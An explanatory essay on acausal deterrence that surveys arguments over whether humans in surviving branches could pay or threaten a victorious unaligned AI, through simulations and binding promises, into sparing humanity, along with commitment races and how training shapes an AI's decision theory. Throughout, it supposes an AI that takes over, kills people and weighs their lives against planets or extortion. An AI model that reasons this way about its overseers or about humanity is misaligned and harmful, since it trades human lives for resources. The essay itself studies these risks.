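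Matolcsi replies to Bushnaq that, to change its copies' behaviour, the AI would have to reward them for killing. The hard part, he says, is offering more than the humans do, and an AI with linear utility wouldn't give up several planets to save one. In the example, it would have to offer its copies more than 9 planets in total. If the copies share its goals, the reward is also a weak incentive, because any planet it gave them would have served those goals anyway.

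Bushnaq, whose case doesn't rest on an arms race, compares the situation to two people, Alice and Bob, who would otherwise fight over a pie. If Alice would win with probability 1 − *p*, they might agree that she gets nearly all of it and Bob gets a share on the order of *p*. Bob can't enlarge his share by promising to simulate Alice many times if he wins. Humanity is in Bob's position, and Bushnaq says that if its share is enough to keep people alive for only a year instead of a billion years, that is all it will get.

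Matolcsi and Greenblatt accept this limit and think the share is large enough. Greenblatt suggests that one part in 100 million of the expected resources should be enough to keep the AI from killing people. He gets a similar figure by estimating, conservatively in his view, that evolved species control 1% of all resources and spend a millionth of that on saving others like themselves.

### What would the AI charge?

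Earth is a tiny fraction of a share of the universe, but the AI may lose more than the planet by sparing it. Turning the whole Earth into a factory might be the quickest way to expand into space, in which case building factories elsewhere would delay the AI's expansion. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would make it lose at most one part in 100 million of the resources it could reach, even if rival aliens are expanding towards it.

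If humans have a 0.1 chance of winning, they must give the AI nine times what it loses, or about one part in 11 million of their share of the universe. With one chance in a thousand, they must give about one part in 100,000; with one in a million, 1%; and with one in 100 million, everything. Matolcsi notes that if the 8 billion people now alive divided the universe equally, 80 of them would own one part in 100 million. With a 0.1 chance of winning, the shares of about 720 people would compensate the AI for a year's delay.

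The 10 planets in Matolcsi's proposal are far too few to make an AI with linear utility wait if it expects to lose galaxies by doing so. Such an AI would kill everyone immediately, store their minds and collect the 2 planets offered for running uploads. Matolcsi calls 10 a made-up number and says the simulators should find out how much each AI expects to lose, then offer it significantly more.

A year's delay might also endanger the AI's victory because, according to habryka, it would give someone else another year to build a hostile AI, or an asteroid another year to hit. Matolcsi doesn't see why the AI would need to hunt down everyone in Argentina to secure its victory. Greenblatt thinks that changing how an AI takes over would require it to give up far more than changing what it does once it has nearly complete control. The AI would also have to give up the most while it is still young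 and perhaps not yet good at predicting what humans in another history would do. A trade that relies on each side predicting the other could fail then, which gives Matolcsi another reason to run simulations.

### How many humans survive to pay?

Soares's remaining doubts are about whether surviving humans could offer the AI enough. Soares points out that giving humanity a 20% chance of survival doesn't mean humans survive in 20% of the branches that start from today. The 20% might instead reflect uncertainty about whether aligning an AI is easy enough that nearly every branch succeeds or so hard that nearly every branch fails. If it is hard, survival might require many lucky quantum events, and each event with even odds halves the share of branches that survive. After 75 of them, the share is 2^−75, or about one in 4 × 10^22, and the survivors would have to give up all their matter in exchange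 for a single star for those who died.

He describes 2^−75 as the threshold for buying a star, not as an estimate of the survivors' share. But he guesses that if the survivors have to be the same people as the victims, their share is far smaller than that. Going back further in time gives more survivors, because small quantum differences decades ago would have led to different people being born. But those survivors are more distant relatives of the people who died, and they have many more lost populations to rescue.

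Matolcsi and Greenblatt argue that Soares can't consistently believe the outcome is so nearly settled and think his own work on AI safety is worthwhile. Greenblatt supposes that if Soares had never been born, the risk of an AI takeover would be higher by one in ten billion. His birth depended on roughly one quantum coin toss, so one toss can change the odds by one in ten billion, vastly more than 2^−75. Soares agrees that 75 lucky events could very likely save humanity if they had begun 50 years ago. He is less sure about events starting today, and his best guess is that 75 would not be enough.

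The argument gives good reason to reject a share of 2^−75 measured from decades back, but the share could still be too small to make up for a year's delay. Greenblatt himself says that if only one branch in ten billion survived, trade would be difficult.

He proposes a kind of insurance to get round the problem. For example, three inhabited planets might each have an independent 50% chance of losing to their own AI. Before any of them knows the outcome, they agree that those that survive will spend up to a thousandth of their resources on saving the others. The chance that a given planet loses and no survivor is left to save it falls from one in two to one in eight. Soares replies that the failures may not be independent. He compares humanity to a lifelong smoker with a large tumour who wants to join an insurance pool, and expects more competent civilisations to see the tumour and decline.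 Greenblatt answers that the smoker should have joined at the age of ten.

This part of the dispute concerns decision theory as well as the size of the reward. If the AI judges its policies from a point before it knew how hard alignment was, it can use the 20%, and a small reward is enough. If it treats the difficulty as known, it has to use the share of branches that survive, and the required reward may be more than anyone can offer. Soares is suspicious of deals that hold only if nobody thinks about them too hard, and he admits that no one yet has a good account of which logical facts an updateless agent should ignore.

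### Other bidders

Even human survivors with plenty of resources might face competition. Soares suggests that an AI in another branch could offer to turn its last two planets into paperclips if this AI turns its last planet into staples. That offer may be better than the humans' offer if the other AI's branch makes up a larger share of reality than theirs.

Matolcsi expects such rivals to be rare. Many humans would give up far more than one planet in a history where they won to save the Earth in a history where they lost, because they value the Earth more than the planets they would give up. Two AIs that value planets linearly have no such reason to trade. Once each planet is weighted by its branch's share of reality, one AI gains from a swap only if the other loses, unless they can agree on something they both like, such as an object that is both a paperclip and a corkscrew. Most rivals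 also don't need to ask for the Earth. An AI with billions of planets can give one to the staple-maker and still spare the humans, so competition raises what the humans must offer only if somebody wants the Earth in particular or there are very many rivals.

Soares has since dropped one of his objections, that the winners couldn't work out which of a huge range of AIs to simulate. While settling the terms of a $100 bet he had offered Soares, Matolcsi persuaded him that simulators could look for real alien species in their own territory that were about to launch a hostile AI, and test those AIs. An AI should accept the deal as long as it can't tell whether it is being tested this way. Another commenter still thinks an ideal reasoner could tell, and Soares agrees that it might be hard to fool a superintelligence with invented worlds.

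But Soares thinks the aliens also make the simulations unnecessary. The observers could introduce themselves to the AI, buy its makers for one star and give them another to live on, instead of hiding and later giving the AI two stars for letting its makers have one. An AI that expected such buyers would have a reason to keep copies of the people it killed. He doubts that this should comfort anyone, since the buyers might have their own uses for human minds. Greenblatt notes that copying an uploaded mind takes almost no resources, so a sale to strange buyers needn't prevent a sale to kind ones.

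Offering a reward removes the decision-theoretic objection that an AI should refuse threats. Whether the number of simulations matters still depends on the AI's decision theory, but an AI that compares policies can accept the offer even if no simulations are run. The delay and the rival bidders affect only how large the reward must be. The scarcity of survivors also affects its size, by an amount that depends on what knowledge the AI agrees to disregard. Soares was willing to leave out simulations and ask only whether surviving humans, or other kind civilisations, would have enough to offer.

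## Who commits first, and would the promise be kept?

Surviving humans could own more than enough planets to persuade an AI to spare people in another history, and still decide to keep every planet for themselves. Suppose humans have a 10% chance of winning and value the Earth as much as 10 ordinary planets. Before anyone knows who will win, they promise 2 planets to each of the nine copies of the AI if it spares its simulated humans. If the promise works, the AI leaves the Earth alone whenever humans lose, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 planets to them on average. They give up 18 planets when they win, or 0.1 × 18 = 1.8 on average. Judged in advance, the promise leaves them 7.2 planets better off.

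Then they win and owe 18 planets, though handing them over can no longer save anyone. Such a plan is time-inconsistent, meaning that it is worth adopting, but when the time comes to carry it out, the planner would do better to drop it. A plan to punish has the same problem. An AI that understands people well can work this out beforehand, and if it concludes that they will break their promise, it ignores the promise, however sincerely they made it.

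The deterrer's way of deciding therefore matters as much as the AI's. Humans who follow CDT won't pay, for the same reason that a CDT agent won't spare anyone because of a forecast alone. Updateless humans will pay, because they still judge the promise as they would have before they won. Under EDT, the answer depends on whether the history in which humans lost is real. If it is, perhaps as another branch of a quantum multiverse, a human's payment is evidence that the AI there foresaw it and showed mercy. If she is sure no such history exists, paying is only a loss. Everyone else will pay only if they value keeping their word for its own sake, or if something physically stops them from breaking it.

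### Can anyone bind the winners now?

In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, advised Matolcsi against making such a promise. He thought Matolcsi should commit only to thinking the argument through once superintelligence has arrived, and to running the scheme if it still looked good. He thought acausal trade might be dangerous and saw no need for a stronger commitment. Dai doubted that a binding promise was possible, because he could think of nothing people do today that would bind their successors. If he is right, the AI can't know whether anyone will ever run the simulations, and the scheme is a much weaker deterrent.

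Matolcsi wanted to make a promise because he expected to change. He feared for everyone he loved, and giving up a few planets to save them seemed a tiny sacrifice. After a million safe years, he might look at 10 good planets and decide that the trade was a waste. Promising only to think carefully wouldn't help, because he suspected that once he had nothing left to fear, he would think carefully and then keep the planets. He suggested promising to go ahead unless serious new drawbacks appeared or the tradeoff turned out very different from how it looked in 2024.

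Updateless decision theory doesn't remove this worry. An updateless agent disregards what it learns about who won, but it still acts on its values, and Matolcsi was afraid that his values would change.

Dai asked why a future self should keep an earlier self's commitment. A child might vow to spend all his adult money on comic books and action figures, but the adult would ignore the vow. Another commenter knew of a few adults who had made such commitments to themselves, but wouldn't believe most people who said they would follow through. Someone else asked how Dai could hold this view while favouring updateless decision theory, which also asks a later self to do things that no longer look worthwhile. Dai answered that if his future self follows such a theory, it will be because he thinks the theory is right, not because of an earlier commitment. On this view, people today can't make their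 successors reliable deterrers and can only guess whether those successors will agree with them.

Matolcsi then reduced the child's vow to a solemn promise of one hundred-millionth of his future money, which would be one cent for an adult with $1 million. Matolcsi thought a rich adult would usually keep that promise, and he was asking no more of future people.

Dai replied that such a promise is a small sacrifice only because extra money does less and less for people today, who use up their best opportunities first. Future people may instead turn resources directly into whatever they ultimately value, so the last planet would do as much good as the first. If they own a billion planets, giving up a hundred-millionth would lose them the full value of 10 planets. Dai granted that they might keep the promise out of moral uncertainty, in case they owed something to their former selves, but he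 doubted that they would see it that way. Another commenter called this a very strong assertion, since many people who say what they want from the future are trying to form such a contract with it.

Dai may be right about what most future people would prefer, but most of them don't have to contribute. Soares had raised a related worry, guessing that one big universe is more than twice as good as two small ones. If so, the winners would rather keep their planets. Matolcsi answered that people who disagree can give up part of their own share. Somebody will do this unless the future contains no such minority or forbids it to act. On the earlier figures, about 720 people could compensate the AI even for a year's delay. It is much easier to believe that a few hundred people out of 8 billion will keep their word than that humanity as a whole will.

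### What a doubtful promise is worth

One commenter replied to Dai that a young AI wouldn't know whether the winners would keep their promise, so it would put the chance at 0.5 and still want the deal. But with a reward of 2 planets per copy, a 0.5 chance only makes the AI indifferent. If the reward were certain, its expected value would be 0.1 × 9 × 2 = 1.8 planets. At a 0.5 chance it is 0.9 planets, the same as the AI's expected loss from sparing humans. If the AI put the chance any lower, it would kill them.

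A larger reward leaves more room for doubt.

| Reward per copy | Total bill if humans win | Chance of payment at which the AI breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 2 planets | 18 planets | 50% |
| 10 planets | 90 planets | 10% |
| 100 planets | 900 planets | 1% |

But a larger reward also gives the winners more reason to break their promise. If doubling the reward more than halves the AI's confidence that they will keep the promise, the larger promise deters less than the smaller one. The commenter's 0.5 also only expresses ignorance. An AI that has read human history has plenty of evidence about which promises people keep, and its estimate could be much higher or lower.

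Matolcsi meant his post to be part of that evidence. He hopes an AI that finds it will infer that civilisations unsure of their chances often make such plans, and that some carry them out. The post can do this without binding anyone, as long as it reliably indicates what people like him will do.

Institutions might provide a stronger guarantee. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* compares agreements about the far future with insuring a house against lightning. The owner and the insurer can both gain from a contract made beforehand, but it is too late to make one after lightning strikes. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* gives the example of the United States and China agreeing to share future resources while neither knows which might dominate. AI systems could help the parties bind themselves, and third parties could enforce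 the terms.

A country that doesn't get its share can complain, but no one can do so in acausal deterrence. The people who benefit from the promise are in another history, and the copies that might claim a reward don't exist until the winners choose to run them, so whoever enforces the promise would have to act without being asked. A friendly AI could do this if its makers built the promise into it. But Dai objected even more strongly to building updateless decision theory into AIs than to relying on it himself, because if the theory endorses itself, the AIs would never give it up. A promise that is harder to revoke deters better but does more harm if it turns out to be a mistake.

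### Refusing before reading the threat

The AI can also try to bind itself, which could cancel Nelson's head start. He made his promise in 2007, and his imagined rogue AI doesn't arrive until 2040. But if, before looking at the world, the AI makes itself unable to understand threats, as the 2010 objection to his scheme suggested, then every faithful copy in a simulation does the same, and promising first gives Nelson no advantage.

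The reply in that discussion was that modifying itself to ignore threats does not protect the AI from people who have committed to punishing it either way. An AI that realises this may decide to remain responsive to threats. But that AI has already thought about its deterrers, and the objection assumed one that modifies itself before doing so. The reply therefore works only if the AI realises, without having observed the world, that somebody might punish it for modifying itself.

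A calculation from the same discussion estimates when an AI should blind itself. Let *B* be the AI's chance of finishing its calculation if it takes the Earth, *G* its chance if it leaves the Earth alone, and *N* the probability that it isn't in a simulation. An AI that blinds itself takes the Earth and succeeds only if it isn't in a simulation, so its chance of success is *B* × *N*. An AI that doesn't blind itself leaves the Earth alone and succeeds with probability *G*, so blinding itself is worthwhile only if *BN* is greater than *G*. Nelson's AI needs few resources, so *B* might be 0.999 and *G* 0.99. *N* would then have to be above about 0.991, so a 1% chance of being in a simulation is enough to stop the AI from blinding itself.

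The calculation treats *N* as fixed. If the humans abandon their simulations when they see that the AI has blinded itself, then blinding itself raises *N* to 1, and the AI should do it. The calculation favours deterrence only on the assumption that the humans will punish the AI even if it blinds itself, which is the point in dispute.

### A game between two histories

The AI can commit now to refusing and the humans can commit now to punishing, or either side can wait and respond to what the other has done. Suppose the penalty is 2 planets per copy, and the humans inflict it by ruining 2 planets of their own. Suppose also that if neither side commits, they reach the compromise described earlier, in which each bears half of the AI's expected loss of 0.9 planets. The table shows what each side expects to gain or lose compared with having no deterrence.

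| | Humans wait | Humans bind themselves to punish |
|---|---|---|
| AI waits | AI −0.45, humans +8.55 | AI −0.9, humans +9 |
| AI binds itself to refuse | AI 0, humans 0 | AI −1.8, humans −1.8 |

The game is a version of Chicken, in which each side wants to be the only one that has committed. If only the AI commits to ignoring the threat, the humans see no point in punishing it, and it loses nothing. If only the humans commit to punishing it, the AI gives in and they never have to carry out the punishment. If both commit, the copies kill their simulated humans and the winners ruin 18 planets in response, which is the worst outcome for both sides.

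The AI does better to bind itself if it thinks there is less than a one-in-three chance that the humans have bound themselves. (This threshold is lower than the earlier one for committed punishers because an AI that waits can now reach a compromise with humans who aren't committed.) The humans do better to bind themselves if they think there is less than a one-in-five chance that the AI has. Both conditions can hold at once, for instance if the AI puts the humans' chance at 0.3 and the humans put the AI's at 0.1, in which case both sides bind themselves and end up in conflict.

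Reasoning about each other's reasoning doesn't help the two sides. A comment on Martín Soto's 2024 post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* shows this with "HawkBot", a player that never swerves. The best response to HawkBot is to swerve. But if opponents can predict that you will swerve, they have a reason to become HawkBots, so it seems you shouldn't. If you never swerve, though, you are a HawkBot yourself and will crash when you meet another one.

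The two sides can't see each other equally well, though the table treats them alike. The humans can run a copy of the AI and examine its code to check whether it has bound itself. The AI can't inspect people in another history, so it must rely on their writings and its general knowledge of humans. A commitment doesn't help if the other side can't see it. In an online discussion of such contests, Lee compares a committed agent to a rock with an ultimatum and doubts that any intelligent being with real power could turn itself into one convincingly enough. This doubt is a bigger problem for the humans than for the AI, because the humans can inspect the AI's commitment.

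Offering a reward doesn't end the contest either, because the two sides can still disagree about how large it should be. In the example, any reward between 1 and 10 planets per copy leaves both sides better off. If the AI has committed to accepting no less than 8 and the humans have committed to offering no more than 3, they make no deal and the AI kills everyone.

### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes the general form of this contest. He considers agents who look only at the consequences of their options, not at whether someone's past malice produced those options. Such agents threaten anyone who might give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they worry enough about their reputation. Each gains by committing before it learns what the others have done, though all would do better if they learned more first. AIs may be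 especially prone to such races because they can make drastic commitments just by altering their code.

Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making a great many commitments at once. He once resolved to be updateless from then on, but was later glad that he couldn't bind himself to it.

In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs each bind themselves to punish bullies. One counts any demand beyond the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet years later, each sees the other's demand as bullying, and they fight an all-out war that neither wanted. The humans and the victorious AI are even further apart on what counts as bullying, since what one side considers law enforcement the other may consider extortion. Kokotajlo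 doesn't claim that such disasters are the default outcome, but he thinks the stakes are high enough that the problem deserves much more thought.

One reply to Kokotajlo is that an agent can make bullying unprofitable without always refusing. Suppose two people are dividing $10 and one considers $5 each fair. If the other demands $6, the first can agree with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that the demand brings in slightly less than $5 on average. In the planets game, the humans gain 0.45 planets by binding themselves if the AI always gives in. If the AI instead refuses just over one time in 24, they gain nothing. If the humans bind themselves anyway, the AI loses about 0.94 planets under this policy instead of 0.9.

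That defence takes little effort, but it works only if the humans take it into account before committing themselves. They may have committed early to keep the AI's policy from influencing them. DiGiovanni found the same weakness in committing to fair demands. The two sides also need similar ideas of a fair compromise, which Kokotajlo's warring AIs lacked.

*Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) proposes a less rigid kind of commitment. When an agent becomes aware of a possibility it had never conceived of, it revises its prior to include that possibility and then reconsiders its plan. An AI that had bound itself to refuse threats before it thought of simulators could change its mind once it thought of them. This would protect it from some rash commitments but also give the humans another chance to deter it, so an AI that cared mainly about its bargaining position might prefer to be less open-minded.

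### What does it mean to be first?

*The Commitment Races problem* explains that who commits first depends on which commitments each agent has learned about by the time it chooses, not on clock time. If the humans run a copy of the AI, see it refuse and then drop the scheme, the AI's refusal is logically prior to their decision, although Nelson's promise came decades earlier. If the AI works out that they will punish refusal regardless, and gives in, their policy is logically prior, even if they haven't yet built a simulation.

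It is harder to say who commits first when each side tries to predict the other. If two programs each run the other to the end before picking the best response, neither ever finishes, because each is waiting for the other's answer. One has to stop and act on a guess, and the other can then respond to what it does. Where a program stops depends on how it works, and the game doesn't determine which should stop first.

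In the comments on Soto's post, Yudkowsky says an updateless agent never has to stay ignorant to avoid such problems, because it can learn whatever it likes and respond as its past self would have wanted. Soto agrees, but says the agent still has to decide in advance whether its actions should depend on what it learns. If they depend on what the other side does, it can avoid a collision, but the other side can exploit it. Soto knows of no rule for making this choice that doesn't depend on the agent's prior beliefs.

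One commenter suggests that agents should use everything they calculate but stay updateless about what they observe. Thinking clearly would then never put them at a disadvantage. A victorious AI that followed this rule would ignore the observation that it had won, but not its conclusions about what the humans would do. If it worked out that the humans were bound to punish it, they would count as having moved first, and the AI would give in.

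Soto objects that the line between calculation and observation isn't sharp, and that agents who ignore the rule may be able to exploit those who follow it. The two sides also can't settle the matter by appealing to the correct decision theory, because they may disagree about which theory that is. The commenter accepts that an agent following the rule would sometimes lose out. There is no agreed theory for determining which side in such a contest is first.

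Greater intelligence might not settle who commits first either. Soto points out that as an AI gets better at Go, it can beat humans more easily, but not copies of itself. Smarter agents find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to get a little more for themselves. In acausal deterrence, the humans can predict the AI much better than it can predict them. In Chicken, that can be a handicap, because a driver who knows the other won't swerve does better by swerving.

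## What way of deciding would training produce?

Two agents can dispute who committed first only if each has a settled way of deciding. An AI that comes out of training may not have one. Developers adjust a learned system until it does well on its training cases, and in nearly all of those cases the decision theories lead to the same choice. If a user asks for a working program, an agent following CDT, EDT or updateless decision theory would write one, so a high score for the program doesn't favour any of the three.

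The theories recommend different actions only in unusual cases, such as those where a predictor or a copy responds to the system's policy. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, accepts that the differences probably don't matter in most situations. But he thinks they may matter more often for AI, because successful software normally exists in many copies, and it is easy to make a program play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that people could also stage Newcomb's problem in real life, since the predictor only has to be accurate enough for EDT to recommend taking one box. With the usual payoffs, the predictor has to be right only slightly more than half the time.

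Developers could deliberately train a system on cases involving predictors. Researchers already use such cases to test language models, as in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), but a test given after training doesn't change what the system has learned. Without deliberate training, how a system treats predictors is a by-product of its other training.

Training can have by-products that are hard to foresee. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of an agent rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right rather than to look for the coin. Similarly, an AI that refuses blackmail during training might have learned a principle about threats, or only a habit of turning down strange requests. *Fitness-Seekers* (Redwood Research, 2026) says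 training could also produce "kludges", mixtures of motives that together lead to the behaviour training favours. A kludge could act like a CDT agent in one situation and an updateless agent in another.

### Learning to take both boxes

Some of the earliest experiments used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Mayer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016) tested basic agents of this kind on versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. The agents learned the action with the highest expected utility, and the paper suggests borrowing techniques from CDT for situations where that is undesirable.

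Trial and error could lead an agent to take one box. Suppose a predictor forecasts each choice separately and is right 75% of the time. An agent that records what it gets will find that one box pays more on average. It will learn to take one box, as EDT recommends, without any theory about why.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study a different kind of predictor, one that knows the agent's policy (how likely it is to make each choice) but not what it will do on a given occasion. They consider this more realistic for AI, because a program can make choices that look random, but anyone with its source code can work out how likely each choice is.

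In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 units and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. If the agent's policy is to take one box with probability *p*, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability *p*. Taking one box is then worth 10*p* on average, and taking both is worth 10*p* + 5. The policy as a whole is worth

*p* × 10*p* + (1 − *p*) × (10*p* + 5) = 5 + 5*p*.

Always taking one box is the best policy and earns 10 every time. But Bell and colleagues consider value-based learners, which estimate how much each act earns and come to favour the act with the higher estimate. Whatever *p* is, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, so the learner comes to take both more often, even though this lowers *p* and reduces what either act earns. If the learner keeps trying each act from time to time, the only policy it can settle on is taking both boxes, which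 earns 5.

In general, such a learner can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy, meaning that if the agent follows it, no available act would do better than the ones it selects. This is close to what a CDT agent requires of its own choices. The result is weaker for a learner that stops experimenting. Suppose it starts by choosing at random, and gets 5 the first time it takes both boxes and 10 the first time it takes one. It might then take one box forever, which is the best policy, but only because it never discovers that taking both would have yielded 15.

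What training produces also depends on the type of learner. Bell and colleagues mention earlier work on learners that assign values to whole policies rather than to single acts. If such a learner took one box for a month, then both boxes for a month, and compared its earnings, it would settle on one box.

Some learners never settle on a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, Death predicts an agent's policy and goes to whichever of two cities he expects to find it in. The only ratifiable policy is to choose between the cities with equal probability, but a learner that nearly always picks whichever act currently looks better can't do that. Bell and colleagues also simulated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that copies the learner's probabilities, with a loss ten times as bad as a win is good. The learners kept switching moves, at longer and longer intervals, so someone could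 have watched one for a long time and wrongly concluded that it had settled on a move.

### What such a learner would do about deterrence

No developer can train an AI on real takeovers, but the planets example shows what these results would mean for a value-based learner that could face the choice many times. Suppose victorious humans give each copy 2 planets for its own mercy. The learner would learn to spare the humans, as a CDT agent with thirding would, because averaging over all its choices gives every copy equal weight.

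Now suppose the humans run no copies. They estimate the probability that the AI would have spared them, then give it 18 planets multiplied by that probability. A policy of always sparing humans is still worth 0.9 planets when judged in advance. But the learner chooses only in histories where it has won, and sparing the humans in those histories always loses it a planet, so it learns to kill them.

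Threats would work on this learner even where an updateless agent would refuse them. Suppose extortionists approach it more often if it gives in more often, and always carry out their threats. It loses 1 planet if it gives in and 2 if it refuses. If the learner always refused, the extortionists would leave it alone, but each time it faces a threat, it does better by giving in. As long as it keeps facing threats, giving in is the only policy it can settle on.

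Bell and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars. Suppose a car is randomly set to drive carefully or aggressively each day, and other drivers don't know which. The careful days have fewer accidents, so the experiment favours careful driving. But once people know that a type of car is always careful, they may cut it off, which makes its journeys longer and removes some of the safety benefit. The experiment can't measure this effect because it compares acts while other drivers' expectations stay the same.

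These results don't carry over directly to today's language models, because Bell and colleagues leave out policy-gradient methods, including PPO, which developers have widely used to train such models. In their Newcomb example, the simplest policy-gradient method would probably end up taking both boxes too. It makes an act more likely if the act earned more than the alternatives, without accounting for how the predictor responds to the policy. Bell and colleagues suggest that learning to estimate the value of a whole policy could avoid the problem in principle, though they don't know how practical that is.

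A more recent approach uses infra-Bayesian agents, which consider a set of possible environments and prepare for the worst of them. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) argues that neither CDT nor EDT agents accurately represent the causal structure of Newcomb's problem. If developers adopted infra-Bayesian learners, the AI might follow neither theory.

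### When the overseer's theory decides

Even if a system reasons consistently, its behaviour may reflect someone else's decision theory. Oesterheld considers an "approval-directed" agent, which tries to get the highest score from an overseer, a person or program that estimates how much good the agent's act has done. The overseer uses one decision theory to calculate the score and the agent uses another to choose its act, and the two may conflict.

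In one version of Newcomb's problem, the overseer sees how much money the agent has made and scores the agent on that amount, so the agent's own decision theory determines what it does. In another version, the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time. An overseer who follows EDT scores taking one box at 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 and taking both at 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000. An agent that wants a high score will then take one box even if it follows CDT, because its choice causes the score.

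| How the overseer scores the agent | Agent follows CDT | Agent follows EDT |
|---|---|---|
| By the money it sees | Takes both boxes | Takes one box |
| By the act, using EDT | Takes one box | Takes one box |
| By the act, using CDT | Takes both boxes | Takes both boxes |

If an overseer who believes in CDT sees only that the agent took both boxes, she will still conclude that it probably made only $1,000. But if she bases its score on that estimate, it will learn to take one box, which she considers irrational. To teach it to take both, she has to give scores that she knows are inaccurate estimates of what it earned.

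In acausal deterrence, overseers who train an AI can't check what humans in another history do with their planets. They can only score what the AI does, or says it would do, using their own view of how those humans would respond. Oesterheld gives a similar example, in which an agent's decisions are correlated with those of agents in distant parts of the universe. Overseers who follow EDT would teach an AI to spare humans because of a forecast alone, while overseers who follow CDT would teach it that a forecast alone is no reason to spare them. Most people who score AI systems probably have no settled view on this, so their scores might teach a mixture of the two.

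This assumes that the AI wants high scores. *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay about policy-gradient training, challenges that assumption. It calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if the agent reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. Such an agent would rather get the reward for eating a pizza without eating it than eat the pizza and get no reward. An agent may earn plenty of reward in training without having that preference. And even an AI that wants high scores may stop caring what its overseers think about decision theory once it has overpowered them.

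### Would a capable system tidy itself up?

A capable AI might notice that it decides inconsistently and replace its habits with a single theory. But it would have to choose that theory using its existing way of deciding, so the result may depend on what that was. Oesterheld notes that an agent following either CDT or EDT would, if it could, turn itself into something slightly different.

The agent that a CDT agent would rewrite itself into is sometimes called "Son of CDT". Suppose a CDT agent can rewrite itself on Monday and will face two Newcomb problems on Friday. In one, the predictor will scan the agent's code on Tuesday. In the other, the predictor scanned it on Sunday but won't fill the opaque box until Thursday. Both predictors are almost perfectly accurate.

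If the agent rewrites itself on Monday to take one box from the predictor that scans it on Tuesday, it causes that predictor to put in the million. The rewrite can't change the Sunday scan, just as no commitment could change a forecast based on the agent's DNA at birth. The agent therefore makes itself take one box from anyone who examines it after Monday and both boxes from anyone who relies on older information. It takes both boxes from the second predictor, even though that predictor fills its box on Thursday, because the information dates from Sunday.

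A predictor might also never have examined the agent. It could work out from general principles what an agent of this kind would do, perhaps in a distant galaxy or another history. The correlation between its forecast and the agent's choice is then purely logical, and rewriting the agent on Monday has no effect on the forecast. Son of CDT therefore takes both boxes, and it won't later regret this and rewrite itself again, because it can never cause a forecast of that kind to change.

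Whether deterrence works therefore depends on when the AI rewrites itself. Suppose it does so while it is still unclear whether humans will win, and that if they do win, they will recover its code and set aside 18 planets for it, provided it had bound itself to spare them. By ordinary causal reasoning, binding itself then gains the AI the same 0.9 planets on average. This doesn't require the humans to run simulations or the AI to wonder whether it is a copy. If the AI rewrites itself only after it has won, the same offer gives it no reason to spare anyone.

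This could protect humans only if the AI could bind itself before its takeover succeeded, and if humans who defeated it would examine the version that had bound itself. Humans whose history separated from the AI's before it rewrote itself can't influence it this way, however accurate their forecasts. They would have to run copies of the AI, so that it could think its act might cause a reward. Simulations may be a distraction for an updateless AI, as habryka suggested, but they may be the only way to deter Son of CDT across separate histories.

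Son of CDT's response to a threat also depends on when the extortionist examines its code. It will make itself refuse extortionists who would examine it later and leave it alone if they saw that it refuses. It has no such reason to refuse someone who committed to a threat based on an older version of its code, because refusing won't prevent that threat. If it thinks it may be one of the copies that person will punish, it may give in.

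A different starting point would lead to different results, and philosophers disagree about which is correct. Neal argues that taking both boxes is rational even in the realistic cases he describes, and that CDT also gives the right answer in the prisoner's dilemma and in decisions about whether to vote. An AI persuaded by him might see nothing to correct in how it treats old predictions. A system that starts with a mixture of motives is harder to predict. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) warns that a system trained to seek reward might find after deployment that this goal no longer makes sense, and that its reflection "could go in unpredictable directions".

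### Matolcsi and habryka on human reasoning

Matolcsi thinks it quite possible that the first AI to take over won't have resolved the inconsistencies in how it makes decisions. In the comments below *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he called his critics "weirdly overconfident" that it would be an updateless maximiser of expected utility. He suggested it might instead use "something like CDT", which he thinks is how people commonly reason, but habryka objected that people don't respond to threats like that.

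A selfish CDT agent that faces a one-off threat gives in if it would lose less by giving in than by refusing. But people often refuse out of anger, or take revenge when it can no longer do them any good.

habryka is right that people don't behave like a coolly selfish CDT agent. But this doesn't show that they follow another decision theory, because Schwarz's proud CDT agent, which prefers ruin to submission, would do the same. Nor does it tell us how people reason when nobody is threatening them. Someone who defies blackmailers might still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Human behaviour is therefore better evidence for a mixture of motives than for either theory.

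An AI that learned from human writing might pick up human defiance without the strategic reasoning that can justify it. In the planets example, an updateless agent gives in if the humans are likely enough to be committed punishers, but a defiant AI might refuse even if it was certain of being punished. It might also resent a reward if it thought the humans were trying to trick it. habryka expects that "fooling" a young superintelligence would probably provoke retaliation from mature ones. Matolcsi replied that he wasn't trying to fool anyone, since his offers would leave the AI better off.

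Matolcsi imagines that the AI could also ignore the offer for a cruder reason, refusing to give up a tangible planet for a benefit from hypothetical simulators it has never seen. He guesses that such an AI couldn't manage the complicated plot needed to take over the world. But he notes that some people are very shrewd in politics and deception and would never take a simulation argument seriously.

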